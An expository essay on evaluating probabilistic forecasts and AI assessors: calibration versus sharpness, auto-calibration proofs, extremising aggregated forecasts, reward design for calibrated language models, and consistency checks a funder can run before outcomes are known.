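- Hamill's forecaster, named after the author of an earlier example, gave each day's task to one of three students at random. One student's mean was half a unit too high, another's was half a unit too low, and the third had the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Logarithmic score |
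|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

All four histograms were almost flat. The unfocused forecaster passed because its errors on days with an upward shift cancelled those on days with a downward shift. Ranking the forecasters by width, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes, gave the same order as ranking them by score.

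Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the example was unrealistic. They worked with time series, where one can also check that successive percentiles are independent. But Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, uses Mitchell and Wallis's own simulation to point out that the unfocused forecaster can pass that check too. In almost every run, though, it failed a test of whether the percentiles were correlated with the mean of the stated distribution.

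### The calibration that makes the principle true

Gneiting and colleagues left their principle as a conjecture because they had not settled which kind of calibration it needed. *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (Pal, 2009) offered a proof that a forecaster with a flat histogram cannot have a smaller average variance than the ideal forecaster. The proof was wrong, and Pal later gave a counterexample. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) reproduces it.

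One can picture the counterexample as a forecaster that predicts how long repair jobs take. Half of the jobs end when both of two repairs are finished, and each repair takes a day on average. The other half end as soon as either of two repairs is finished, and each takes half a day on average. All the repair times follow exponential distributions. The forecaster always overlooks one of the two repairs, so its predictions are too short for the first kind of job and too long for the second. The two errors cancel exactly in the histogram. Yet this forecaster is sharper than the ideal one, with an average variance of 0.625 compared with 0.656.

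Checking only that forecasts match outcomes on average doesn't catch overconfidence either. Machete considers an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster picks a tenth of that range at random each day and states that the outcome will certainly fall inside it. Averaged over many days, its forecasts match the outcomes perfectly, yet they are much sharper than the ideal forecast and wrong nine times out of ten. An assessor that chooses between 10% and 90% by coin toss also passes this check when the base rate is 50%.

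*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) identified *auto-calibration* as the condition under which a sharper judgment is also a more accurate one. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when it states a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is ordinary calibration applied separately to each stated probability.

The proof is short. Let L(F, y) be the loss under a proper scoring rule when the forecast is F and the outcome is y. Let L(F, F) be the expected loss when the outcome really is drawn from F. Auto-calibration means that, given the forecast F, the outcome Y is drawn from F, so

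E[L(F, Y) | F] = L(F, F).

Averaging both sides over all the forecasts gives

E[L(F, Y)] = E[L(F, F)].

The left side is the forecaster's expected loss. The right side depends only on the forecasts, and it falls as they become more concentrated, so it measures their sharpness. Among auto-calibrated forecasters, the sharper one therefore has the lower expected loss.

With the Brier score, L(p, p) is p(1 − p). The average of this over all items is m(1 − m) − Var(p), where m is the mean judgment. A calibrated assessor's mean judgment equals the base rate ȳ, so

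Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Var(p).

The formula gives 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 for the funder's old version and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 for the new version if it is calibrated. The funder would otherwise have had to wait ten years to calculate these scores. If the new version is not calibrated, the formula doesn't apply to it. For example, if the true success rates are still 40% and 60%, the new version's actual score is 0.33.

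Tsyplakov also shows that the more information a forecaster has, the sharper its best possible forecast. An assessor with no information about individual proposals can be calibrated only by giving all of them the base rate. To vary its judgments and stay calibrated, it needs information that separates good proposals from bad ones.

The proof measures sharpness by expected loss, so which of two calibrated assessors is sharper can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose one assessor gives 10% to 500 proposals and 90% to another 500, while a second gives 0% to 300, 50% to 400 and 100% to 300. If both are calibrated, the first has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.10), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.277 against 0.325). *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a similar reversal between the Brier score and another bounded rule, also for two perfectly calibrated forecasters.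 The ranking doesn't reverse in the funder's original comparison, because a calibrated assessor that gives 10% and 90% to equal groups does at least as well under every proper scoring rule as a calibrated one that gives 40% and 60%.

### When the assessor may be miscalibrated

Tsyplakov acknowledges that perfect auto-calibration is rare in practice. Pohle argues that there is a deeper problem, because forecasters often have to choose between using more information, at the risk of miscalibration, and using less to avoid that risk. Suppose a forecaster in the simulation sees μ only with random noise of variance v, and takes the noisy reading at face value. The expected squared error of its mean forecast is 1 + v, while the climatological forecaster's is 2. At v = 0.5 the noisy forecaster is miscalibrated but still more accurate, with an error of 1.5, while at v = 2 it is less accurate, with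 an error of 3. The sharpness principle can't be used to choose between the two forecasters, because it applies only to calibrated ones.

Sharpness can also be a badly misleading guide to accuracy. Pohle's sign-reversed forecaster knows μ but states a mean of −μ. Its forecasts are exactly as sharp as the ideal forecaster's, but its squared error is 5 instead of 1.

Pohle therefore replaces the principle with a broader one, which is to minimise miscalibration and maximise resolution together. This gives the right answer whether or not the assessor is calibrated. The funder's new version could have a resolution of 0.16, 0.01 or even zero with the same spread, because the spread shows only how much resolution an assessor would have if its probabilities were right.

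Pohle grants that sharpness still has one practical advantage over resolution. It can be measured from the forecasts alone, while resolution has to be estimated from outcomes. Sharpness is therefore useful when someone has established calibration by other means. If the funder has recalibrated both versions on past projects and has good reason to think the corrections still hold, it can compare their corrected judgments on new proposals by spread alone.

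The same proof shows that a calibrated assessor's Brier score should be close to the average of p(1 − p), and the funder can check this as outcomes arrive. That average is 0.09 for the new version, so a Brier score of 0.2 or 0.3 on a reasonable number of projects would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones. Another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

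The second forecaster at least has to know that it rains half the time. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything in advance, by reacting to the outcomes so far and choosing forecasts partly at random. This works even against an opponent who picks each day's weather after seeing all the earlier forecasts.

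One such rule keeps a record for each probability it has forecast. Suppose it has rained too often on the days given 30% and too rarely on the days given 40%. The rule then chooses between 30% and 40% at random. Rain would make the 30% record worse or the 40% record better, depending on the choice, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected effects cancel whether or not it rains. The randomness is essential because, if the opponent could predict the forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine whenever it was not.

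Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a slightly weaker version of the result by treating forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain and be nearly calibrated by stating it in rounded form. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some randomized strategy does as well without the announcement.

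Stricter tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely fail anyone who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some strategy passes just as reliably without any knowledge of the events. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that one should look for expertise not with the calibration error but with the Brier score, which also rewards sorting the days well.

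The trick depends on fast feedback. An assessor that has to judge 1,000 proposals today and won't see the first outcome for ten years has no record to correct. But an AI forecaster could use the trick to build an excellent calibration record on daily questions, and that record would be no evidence that it could judge ten-year projects.

### Testing forecasters against each other

An uninformed forecaster is easier to expose when a better-informed one is forecasting the same events. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a test that Feinberg and Stewart proposed in 2008. The test groups days by the pair of probabilities that two forecasters gave. A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* if its probabilities match the outcome frequencies within every group. In the alternating-rain example, it always rains on days when the uninformed forecaster says 50%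 and the expert says 100%, so the uninformed forecaster fails and the expert passes. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, whatever the other forecaster does. Al-Najjar and Weinstein designed a related test that an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to pass when an informed one is present.

Suppose 450 of the 500 proposals that the new version rates at 90% succeed, so it is calibrated at that level. The old version gave 60% to 280 of these proposals, and 270 of them succeed (96%). It gave 40% to the other 220, and 180 of them succeed (82%). The new version is then not cross-calibrated, because the old version's ratings still help predict which of these proposals succeed. The funder would do better to combine the two versions than to discard the old one.

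The test needs outcomes, sometimes a great many. Strähl and Ziegel simulated two forecasters who each used five probability ranges, giving 25 possible pairs. The first forecaster always stated the range containing the true probability, but still passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 events and 85% of runs with a million, because some pairs came up so rarely that chance pushed their frequencies out of range. The funder's two versions give only four pairs, which is much more manageable.

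### When earlier judgments were too timid

Sometimes an assessor should have been more extreme. Suppose the old version was underconfident, and the proposals it rated at 40% and 60% succeeded 25% and 75% of the time. Changing its judgments to 25% and 75% would lower its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875 without improving discrimination. Changing them to 10% and 90% would bring the score back to 0.21, because 90% is as far above the true rate as 60% is below it. If the sorting of the proposals stays the same, a more extreme number improves the expected Brier score only when it is closer to the true success rate than the old one.

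Underconfidence also arises when people average the forecasts of several well-calibrated judges. Suppose two judges start from a 50% prior, look at separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Suppose also that their evidence is independent given the outcome. Odds of 70 to 30 mean that each judge's evidence is 7/3 times as likely if the project will succeed as if it will fail. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of

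(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9,

which is a probability of about 84.5%. The average of the two judgments is still 70%, which is too low, even though each judge is perfectly calibrated.

If each judge always says either 30% or 70%, then over many projects they agree 58% of the time. When they disagree, both methods of combining their estimates give 50%.

| Method | Standard deviation of judgments | Brier score |
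|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20 points | 0.210 |
| Average of the two | 15 points | 0.193 |
| Combined evidence | 26 points | 0.181 |

The average of several judges' estimates is less sharp than a single judge's but more accurate, because it uses more information. It is also underconfident, and correcting that makes it sharper and more accurate.

Tsyplakov (2013) found a similar pattern with two calibrated forecasters who each knew a different past value of a time series. An equal mixture of their forecasts had a better logarithmic score (1.425) than either forecast alone (1.430 and 1.438), but the mixture was not auto-calibrated. A forecaster who knew both values had the best score, 1.418.

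Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages of human forecasts tend to be too timid. One reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays closer to the middle, but the group as a whole knows more. The other is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone who ought to say 95% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only five points, which drags the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this second problem. The usual remedy, called *extremising*, replaces the pooled probability p with

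pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. This multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84.5%, as it should for two judges with independent evidence.

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) averages the forecasters' log-odds and then multiplies the average by a constant fitted to resolved questions. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, this method did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

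The formula pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is wrong if the prior is something else. Suppose only 20% of projects succeed, and two judges with independent evidence each say 40%. Both judges' evidence favours success, because it raised their estimates from 20% to 40%. Combining their evidence gives 64%, but extremising with a = 2 would give 31%.

The right amount of extremising also depends on how much evidence the judges share. If two judges read the same report and both conclude 70%, the combined answer is still 70%. Running one AI model five times on the same proposal mostly reuses the same evidence, so five answers of 70% may justify a combined figure barely above 70%. They would justify 98.6% if each rested on independent evidence.

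## Why do AI assessors become more extreme, and do they become more accurate?

The funder's AI might go from 40% and 60% to 10% and 90% because its developer trained it differently or gave it better evidence, or because someone reworded the prompt. Only some of these changes make its judgments more accurate.

### Stretching forecasts on purpose

Some developers extremise their AI's forecasts, moving them further from 50%, before publishing them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the web, combines several forecasts and can then multiply the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions from prediction markets and public datasets, extremising made the forecasts more accurate, and a multiplier of 2.27 would have been slightly better still, so the original forecasts were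 too close to 50%. Forecasts by human superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) were also too close to 50%, and did best with a multiplier of 1.72.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying the √3 multiplier to a GPT-5.1 forecaster on newer ForecastBench questions made its Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. The two systems' results may differ because the first system stretched a combined forecast, which tends to be too close to 50%, while the second stretched single runs. But the systems also used different models and questions. Stretching did not improve discrimination in either case.

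### Rewards for correct answers

After learning to predict text, a language model goes through post-training, which now usually includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a proposal will succeed, and the model answers "yes" on 60% of its attempts. It is then right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always answering "yes" would make it right 60% of the time, so over many such proposals, training that rewards correct answers pushes it towards doing that. If we take the model's probability to be how often it answers "yes", that probability rises to 100%. The model is then right more often, but its Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, and it has no new information about the proposal. If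 the model states its confidence separately, the reward doesn't depend on that number, so nothing discourages it from always claiming 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind made calibration worse, and Kong and co-authors measured a calibration gap between base models and their post-trained versions. Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

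R = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)².

The model does best by stating q = p, and by choosing the answer most likely to be right, since p² grows with p.

A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it would sometimes favor deliberate errors. A model that gives its best answer and honestly reports 50% confidence would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would earn a higher reward whenever the best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. With the Brier penalty, a deliberate error can never do better, because the expected reward for the best answer is p², where p is its probability of being right, and p² is never negative. In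 Damani and colleagues' experiments, the new reward substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, including on kinds of questions not covered in training.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to forecasting. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into OpenForesight, a set of some 52,000 questions with known answers, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with three different rewards. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's confidence was so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by giving every answer 0% confidence.

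Damani and colleagues' reward fixed this, but the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 without changing which confidence is best. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose, and the Brier score was just as good.

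On 302 later questions, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on general science and knowledge tests. Chandak and colleagues then checked whether its forecasts about events up to 2028 contradicted one another. Contradictions fell by 44% on a measure of how much a trader could earn by betting against the forecasts, and by 19% on a measure that allows for random error. The long-range forecasts are therefore more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

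### More reasoning and better evidence

In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus entered eight language models in a tournament twice each, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen one time in 256, but all the pairs answered the same questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The analysis doesn't report how spread out the forecasts were, so it doesn't show whether the better forecasts were also more extreme. Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in its first guess without adding information.

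Better evidence can improve discrimination while worsening calibration. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research and forecast 1,417 questions about late 2025 using stored web pages, then gave the same models ready-made research summaries. With the summaries, GPT-5.4's resolution rose from 0.057 to 0.068, but its reliability term, which measures calibration error, rose from 0.010 to 0.026, and its Brier score worsened from 0.151 to 0.156. The model was better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, so recalibration could have turned the loss into a gain. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on both terms with its own research, and its Brier score was 0.131, compared with 0.153 with the summaries.

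### Changed scales and side-by-side ratings

The spread can also change when the model stays the same. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). When it rated them one at a time, about 60% got a 3 and almost none got a 1 or 2. Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give each rating to a fifth of the executives. This spread the ratings a little, but only 0.2% of the executives got a 1.

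Rating the executives in groups of three or five spread the scores further, but it also raised the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the model became more lenient. Even when it rated groups of five and was told to use fifths, the model gave a 1 to only 0.8% of executives. Nobody has an objective measure of how good a chief executive is, so this experiment can't show whether the extra spread made the ratings more accurate.

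In the second experiment, one copy of GPT-5-mini wrote job applications, each at one of five quality levels chosen at random, and another copy rated them without knowing the levels. The intended levels served as the benchmark, and the table gives the average gap between them and the ratings.

| | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
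| Scale in fifths | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Rating applications in groups increased the spread of ratings on both scales, and the scale in fifths gave more spread than the ordinary one at every group size. On the ordinary scale, rating five applications together also cut the error by nearly a third, so the extra spread came with greater accuracy. But on the scale in fifths, groups of three gave more spread than single ratings with no change in error. Switching scales changed the error by about 0.01 points on average, which is well within chance. The same model wrote and rated the applications, which weakens the benchmark because the ratings may partly reflect how that model writes a weak application.

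In the third experiment, online workers had transcribed 100 hard-to-read images of text, spread over ten pages. The rater saw a worker's result on one page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%), and estimated the worker's overall score. For a worker who got three out of ten right on that page, GPT-5-mini estimated about 36%. This was much less extreme than the page result, and it was close to the best possible estimate because a bad page is partly bad luck. GPT-5-mini's errors were about 9 points smaller than human raters' errors, and about 13 points smaller when the rating determined the worker's bonus, which made the humans more generous.

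Changing only the range of a scale can also change the scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score 5,497 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted all the scores to a common range. On tasks with fairly clear answers, such as judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, each model's scores were much the same on every scale. On subjective tasks, such as rating summaries, each model's scores agreed much less across scales. The models' agreement with twelve human raters was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Rating research proposals is more like the subjective tasks, so a funder that changes its scale and its model together can't tell which one changed the spread of scores.

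### Confident overrating

AI assessors can also be extremely confident in judgments that are wrong in one direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages answered search queries. The models rated 45–67% of the passages higher than human labelers did, and only 5–12% lower. They often rated irrelevant passages as somewhat relevant but seldom gave them the top score.

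When the models labeled passages as either relevant or not relevant, they agreed with the human labels on 54–75% of passages. Yet their average confidence, the probability they assigned to their chosen label, was above 95% even for wrong answers. With the four-point scale, average confidence was 87–99% for passages they wrongly marked as relevant and 90–99% for passages they correctly marked as relevant. The models' confidence was therefore almost useless for finding their mistakes.

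Yu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of passages in both orders. The models' preference changed with the order in 24–45% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. In about three-quarters of these cases, the model was more than 95% confident both times. When a model preferred the same passage in both orders, it agreed with the human preference 85–93% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish between the passages in some pairs, but their confidence didn't indicate which pairs.

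The ratings also depended on a passage's form. Summarising a passage while keeping its meaning lowered its rating, so an assessor that became more sensitive to length would spread its ratings further apart without getting better at judging quality. The models in this study had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better.

### Leaderboards that reward bold forecasts

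Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's score on average under a proper scoring rule, but a leaderboard ranks actual scores, which depend partly on luck. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions, each with a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another 100 entrants answer 10% or 90% at random. Each needs to be on the right side of at least 15 questions to beat 0.25. The probability of that is about 2% for any one entrant, but 88% for at least one of the 100.

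On the next set of questions, that winner's expected Brier score is 0.41. A developer who adopted it as the new version would get judgments that were much sharper but much less accurate. Using more questions largely removes the problem, because with 300 questions an entrant would have to be right at least 211 times, which practically never happens by luck.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who worries that, because new AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a reason to distrust a narrow win, but not evidence that leaderboards have already selected for overconfidence. Metaculus's spring tournament scored 297 questions, enough to expose bots that made extreme forecasts at random. The bot makers who answered its survey disagreed about whether extremising helps.

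### How the best AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that superforecasters still led every AI system on the benchmark in October 2025. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions.

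The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human score that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

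Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, which on yes-or-no questions means they typically gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. The bots scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and came slightly closer to the professionals in summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

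*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. All these results concern events that resolve fairly soon. On the TASTE benchmark of research judgment, models still trail human experts.

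Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus splits its published scores into calibration and resolution. ForecastBench reports what the research group Epoch AI describes as a Brier Index from 0 to 100%, overall and for each of its two question types. Researchers at the forecasting company FutureSearch publish the split for their own questions, but only for models released by early 2026, so it can't explain the gains since then.

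*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of models on 1,499 questions. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, the Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.134. Resolution, which measures discrimination, rose from 0.054 to 0.085, and the reliability term, which measures calibration error, fell from 0.026 to 0.013, so about 70% of the gain came from better discrimination. Gemini 3 Pro also worked from another model's research, which may have helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used the same research, and resolution also accounted for most of the difference between them (0.009, compared with 0.005 from calibration).

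Much of the remaining miscalibration came from a general bias toward high forecasts rather than from overconfidence. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. A bias of that size adds 0.006 to 0.016 to the reliability term by itself.

Liptay and colleagues' agents, which did their own research, show how far calibration and accuracy can diverge.

| Agent | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution |
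|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The four agents rank in the same order by accuracy as by resolution. Grok was the best calibrated and the least accurate, though it answered only 1,300 of the questions. When agents discriminate equally well, calibration can determine which is more accurate. Liptay and colleagues also built a system that uses techniques such as averaging repeated runs and correcting forecasts with past calibration curves. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119, better than the 0.125 for a plain average of the four agents. Both had a resolution of 0.081, so nearly all of the improvement came from calibration.

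## What can one round of judgments reveal before any outcome is known?

A funder that has just received 1,000 judgments about ten-year projects has no outcomes to check them against. Even very extreme judgments can't prove on their own that the assessor is overconfident.

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the judgment on an item, and suppose the item succeeds with probability exactly p. Then, for every value of p,

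P(success | judgment p) = p,

which is the definition of calibration. If the items have no logical connection, one can imagine such a world for any list of probabilities. For the funder's new version, that world has about 50 successes among the 500 proposals at 10% and about 450 among the 500 at 90%. In another possible world, each group has 250 successes, and the same list is badly overconfident. To tell which world is more likely, the funder has to know something besides the list, such as how often projects usually succeed, how the assessor answers when asked again, or how it judges related questions. A trusted second assessor, or later revisions of the judgments, can also help.

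### Known base rates and known spreads

The new version passes the simplest check because its average judgment matches the base rate. If it had given 90% to 700 proposals and 10% to 300, its average would have been 66%, and a funder who knew that half of such projects succeed could have rejected the numbers without waiting for outcomes.

Base rates for smaller groups can reveal more. Suppose the 500 proposals at 90% are all in biology and the 500 at 10% are all in physics, and that 55% of biology projects and 45% of physics projects have succeeded in the past. Unless one field has changed, the new version is overconfident, because it has turned a difference of 10 points into one of 80. But a mismatch with base rates doesn't always mean overconfidence. An assessor that gave every proposal 50% would miss both fields' rates but still be calibrated overall. Funders also tend to know only how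 the projects they funded turned out. If their panels can pick promising projects at all, those records overstate how often proposed projects would succeed.

When the outcome is a number, its spread sets a limit too. Suppose an AI predicts the score, from 0 to 100, that a panel will give each finished project. Let f be the prediction and Y the final score. If the projects with each prediction f really do average f, then

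Var(Y) = Var(f) + the average variance of Y among projects with the same f.

The last term can't be negative, so calibrated predictions can't vary more than the outcomes do. If final scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the predictions have a standard deviation of 15, the predictions are too spread out to be calibrated.

For yes-or-no outcomes, this limit adds nothing to the base-rate check, because any probabilities that average 50% have a standard deviation of at most 50 points, the same as the outcomes. A belief about how predictable the outcomes are gives a tighter limit. Regressing outcomes on calibrated judgments gives a slope of 1, so the judgments' standard deviation equals that of the outcomes multiplied by the correlation between the two. The new version's spread of 40 points can therefore be calibrated only if its judgments correlate with success at 0.8, compared with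 0.2 for the old version. A funder who thinks nobody can predict ten-year projects with a correlation above 0.4 should expect calibrated judgments to have a spread of at most 20 points. But that ceiling is a guess, and a much better assessor could exceed it.

The classic use of the variance bound is the economist Robert Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981). If a stock's price is the best available forecast of the value of its future dividends, prices should vary less than the values the dividends later justify. Shiller calculated those values from about a century of American data, after removing long-run growth, and found that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile.

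The main objection, from Allan Kleidon's *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models* (1986), is that the bound compares variances across all the ways history could have gone, while Shiller had only one history. If dividends drift without returning to a fixed trend, a rational price moves with each piece of news, but the value calculated afterwards averages over many years of dividends and changes smoothly. Kleidon simulated rational prices and found that they often appeared to break the bound. Prices can also move because investors start to demand a higher or lower return. The funder is in a better position than Shiller if its 1,000 projects are largely independent and resemble the past projects that supplied the spread.

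### Asking the same question again

Suppose the funder runs the new version twice on all 1,000 proposals. Each run assigns 10% to 500 proposals and 90% to the other 500, but 300 proposals switch values between runs.

Each of those 300 proposals has one rating on the wrong side of 50%, whatever happens to the project. So at least 300 of the 2,000 ratings, or 15%, are on the wrong side, compared with about 10% if the ratings were calibrated. The funder has therefore shown that the assessor is overconfident without seeing any outcomes. The argument works whenever clearly more than 20% of the proposals switch.

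The funder can also split the variance of the judgments into a part due to stable differences between proposals and a part due to differences between runs. When a proposal switches, its two ratings are 80 points apart, which gives a variance of 0.8²/2 = 0.32. The other proposals have a variance of zero, so the average variance between runs is 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.16 leaves 0.064 for stable differences between proposals.

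| Source of spread | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between proposals | 0.064 | 25 points |
| Differences between runs | 0.096 | 31 points |
| Total | 0.160 | 40 points |

Random differences between runs can't help predict success. Averaging many runs would remove them and improve the expected Brier score by 0.096, whichever projects succeed. The stable spread of 25 points would still be larger than the old version's 10, but reruns can't show whether the wider spread reflects better discrimination.

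Some models have little randomness to remove. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities about stock returns, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. But its answers to related questions contradicted one another more when the person asking added an irrelevant note, such as that their phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning. A note giving a gut feeling of 70% had one of the largest effects.

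Rerunning the new version or rewording the question would not reveal that it relies on an irrelevant cue in the proposals. If it gave 90% to long proposals and 10% to short ones, it would give the same answers every time. To detect this, the funder would have to edit the proposals, for example by shortening the text without changing the plan or by removing the name of a famous university. Such tests can detect reliance only on cues that someone thinks to vary. They can also mislead, because a famous university may have better laboratories, and its name would then help to predict success.

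### Checking whether judgments fit together

Related questions provide further evidence because some combinations of outcomes are impossible. Paleka and colleagues built ten checks on this principle. Three of them are:

- Negation: the probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%.
- Conditional: the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability that both happen.
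- Expected evidence: the probability of P must equal its average over the cases where Q does and doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose an assessor gives a project a 90% chance of success and its pilot study an 80% chance of working. The assessor also puts the project's chance at 95% if the pilot works and 40% if it doesn't. The last three numbers imply a chance of success of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%, so the four answers can't all be right.

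To put all ten checks on one scale, Paleka and colleagues measure how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. This is the largest improvement in the total logarithmic score that one can guarantee by replacing the forecasts with consistent ones. If an assessor gives success 90% and failure 30%, the second answer implies only a 70% chance of success. The best replacement averages 90% and 70% in log-odds, which gives 82% for success and 18% for failure. The total score then improves by about 0.067 whether the project succeeds or fails. In general, for a probability a of an event and b of its opposite, the guaranteed gain is

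−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

A forecaster fails a check if the gain is at least 0.01, roughly what answers of 50% and 60% would give.

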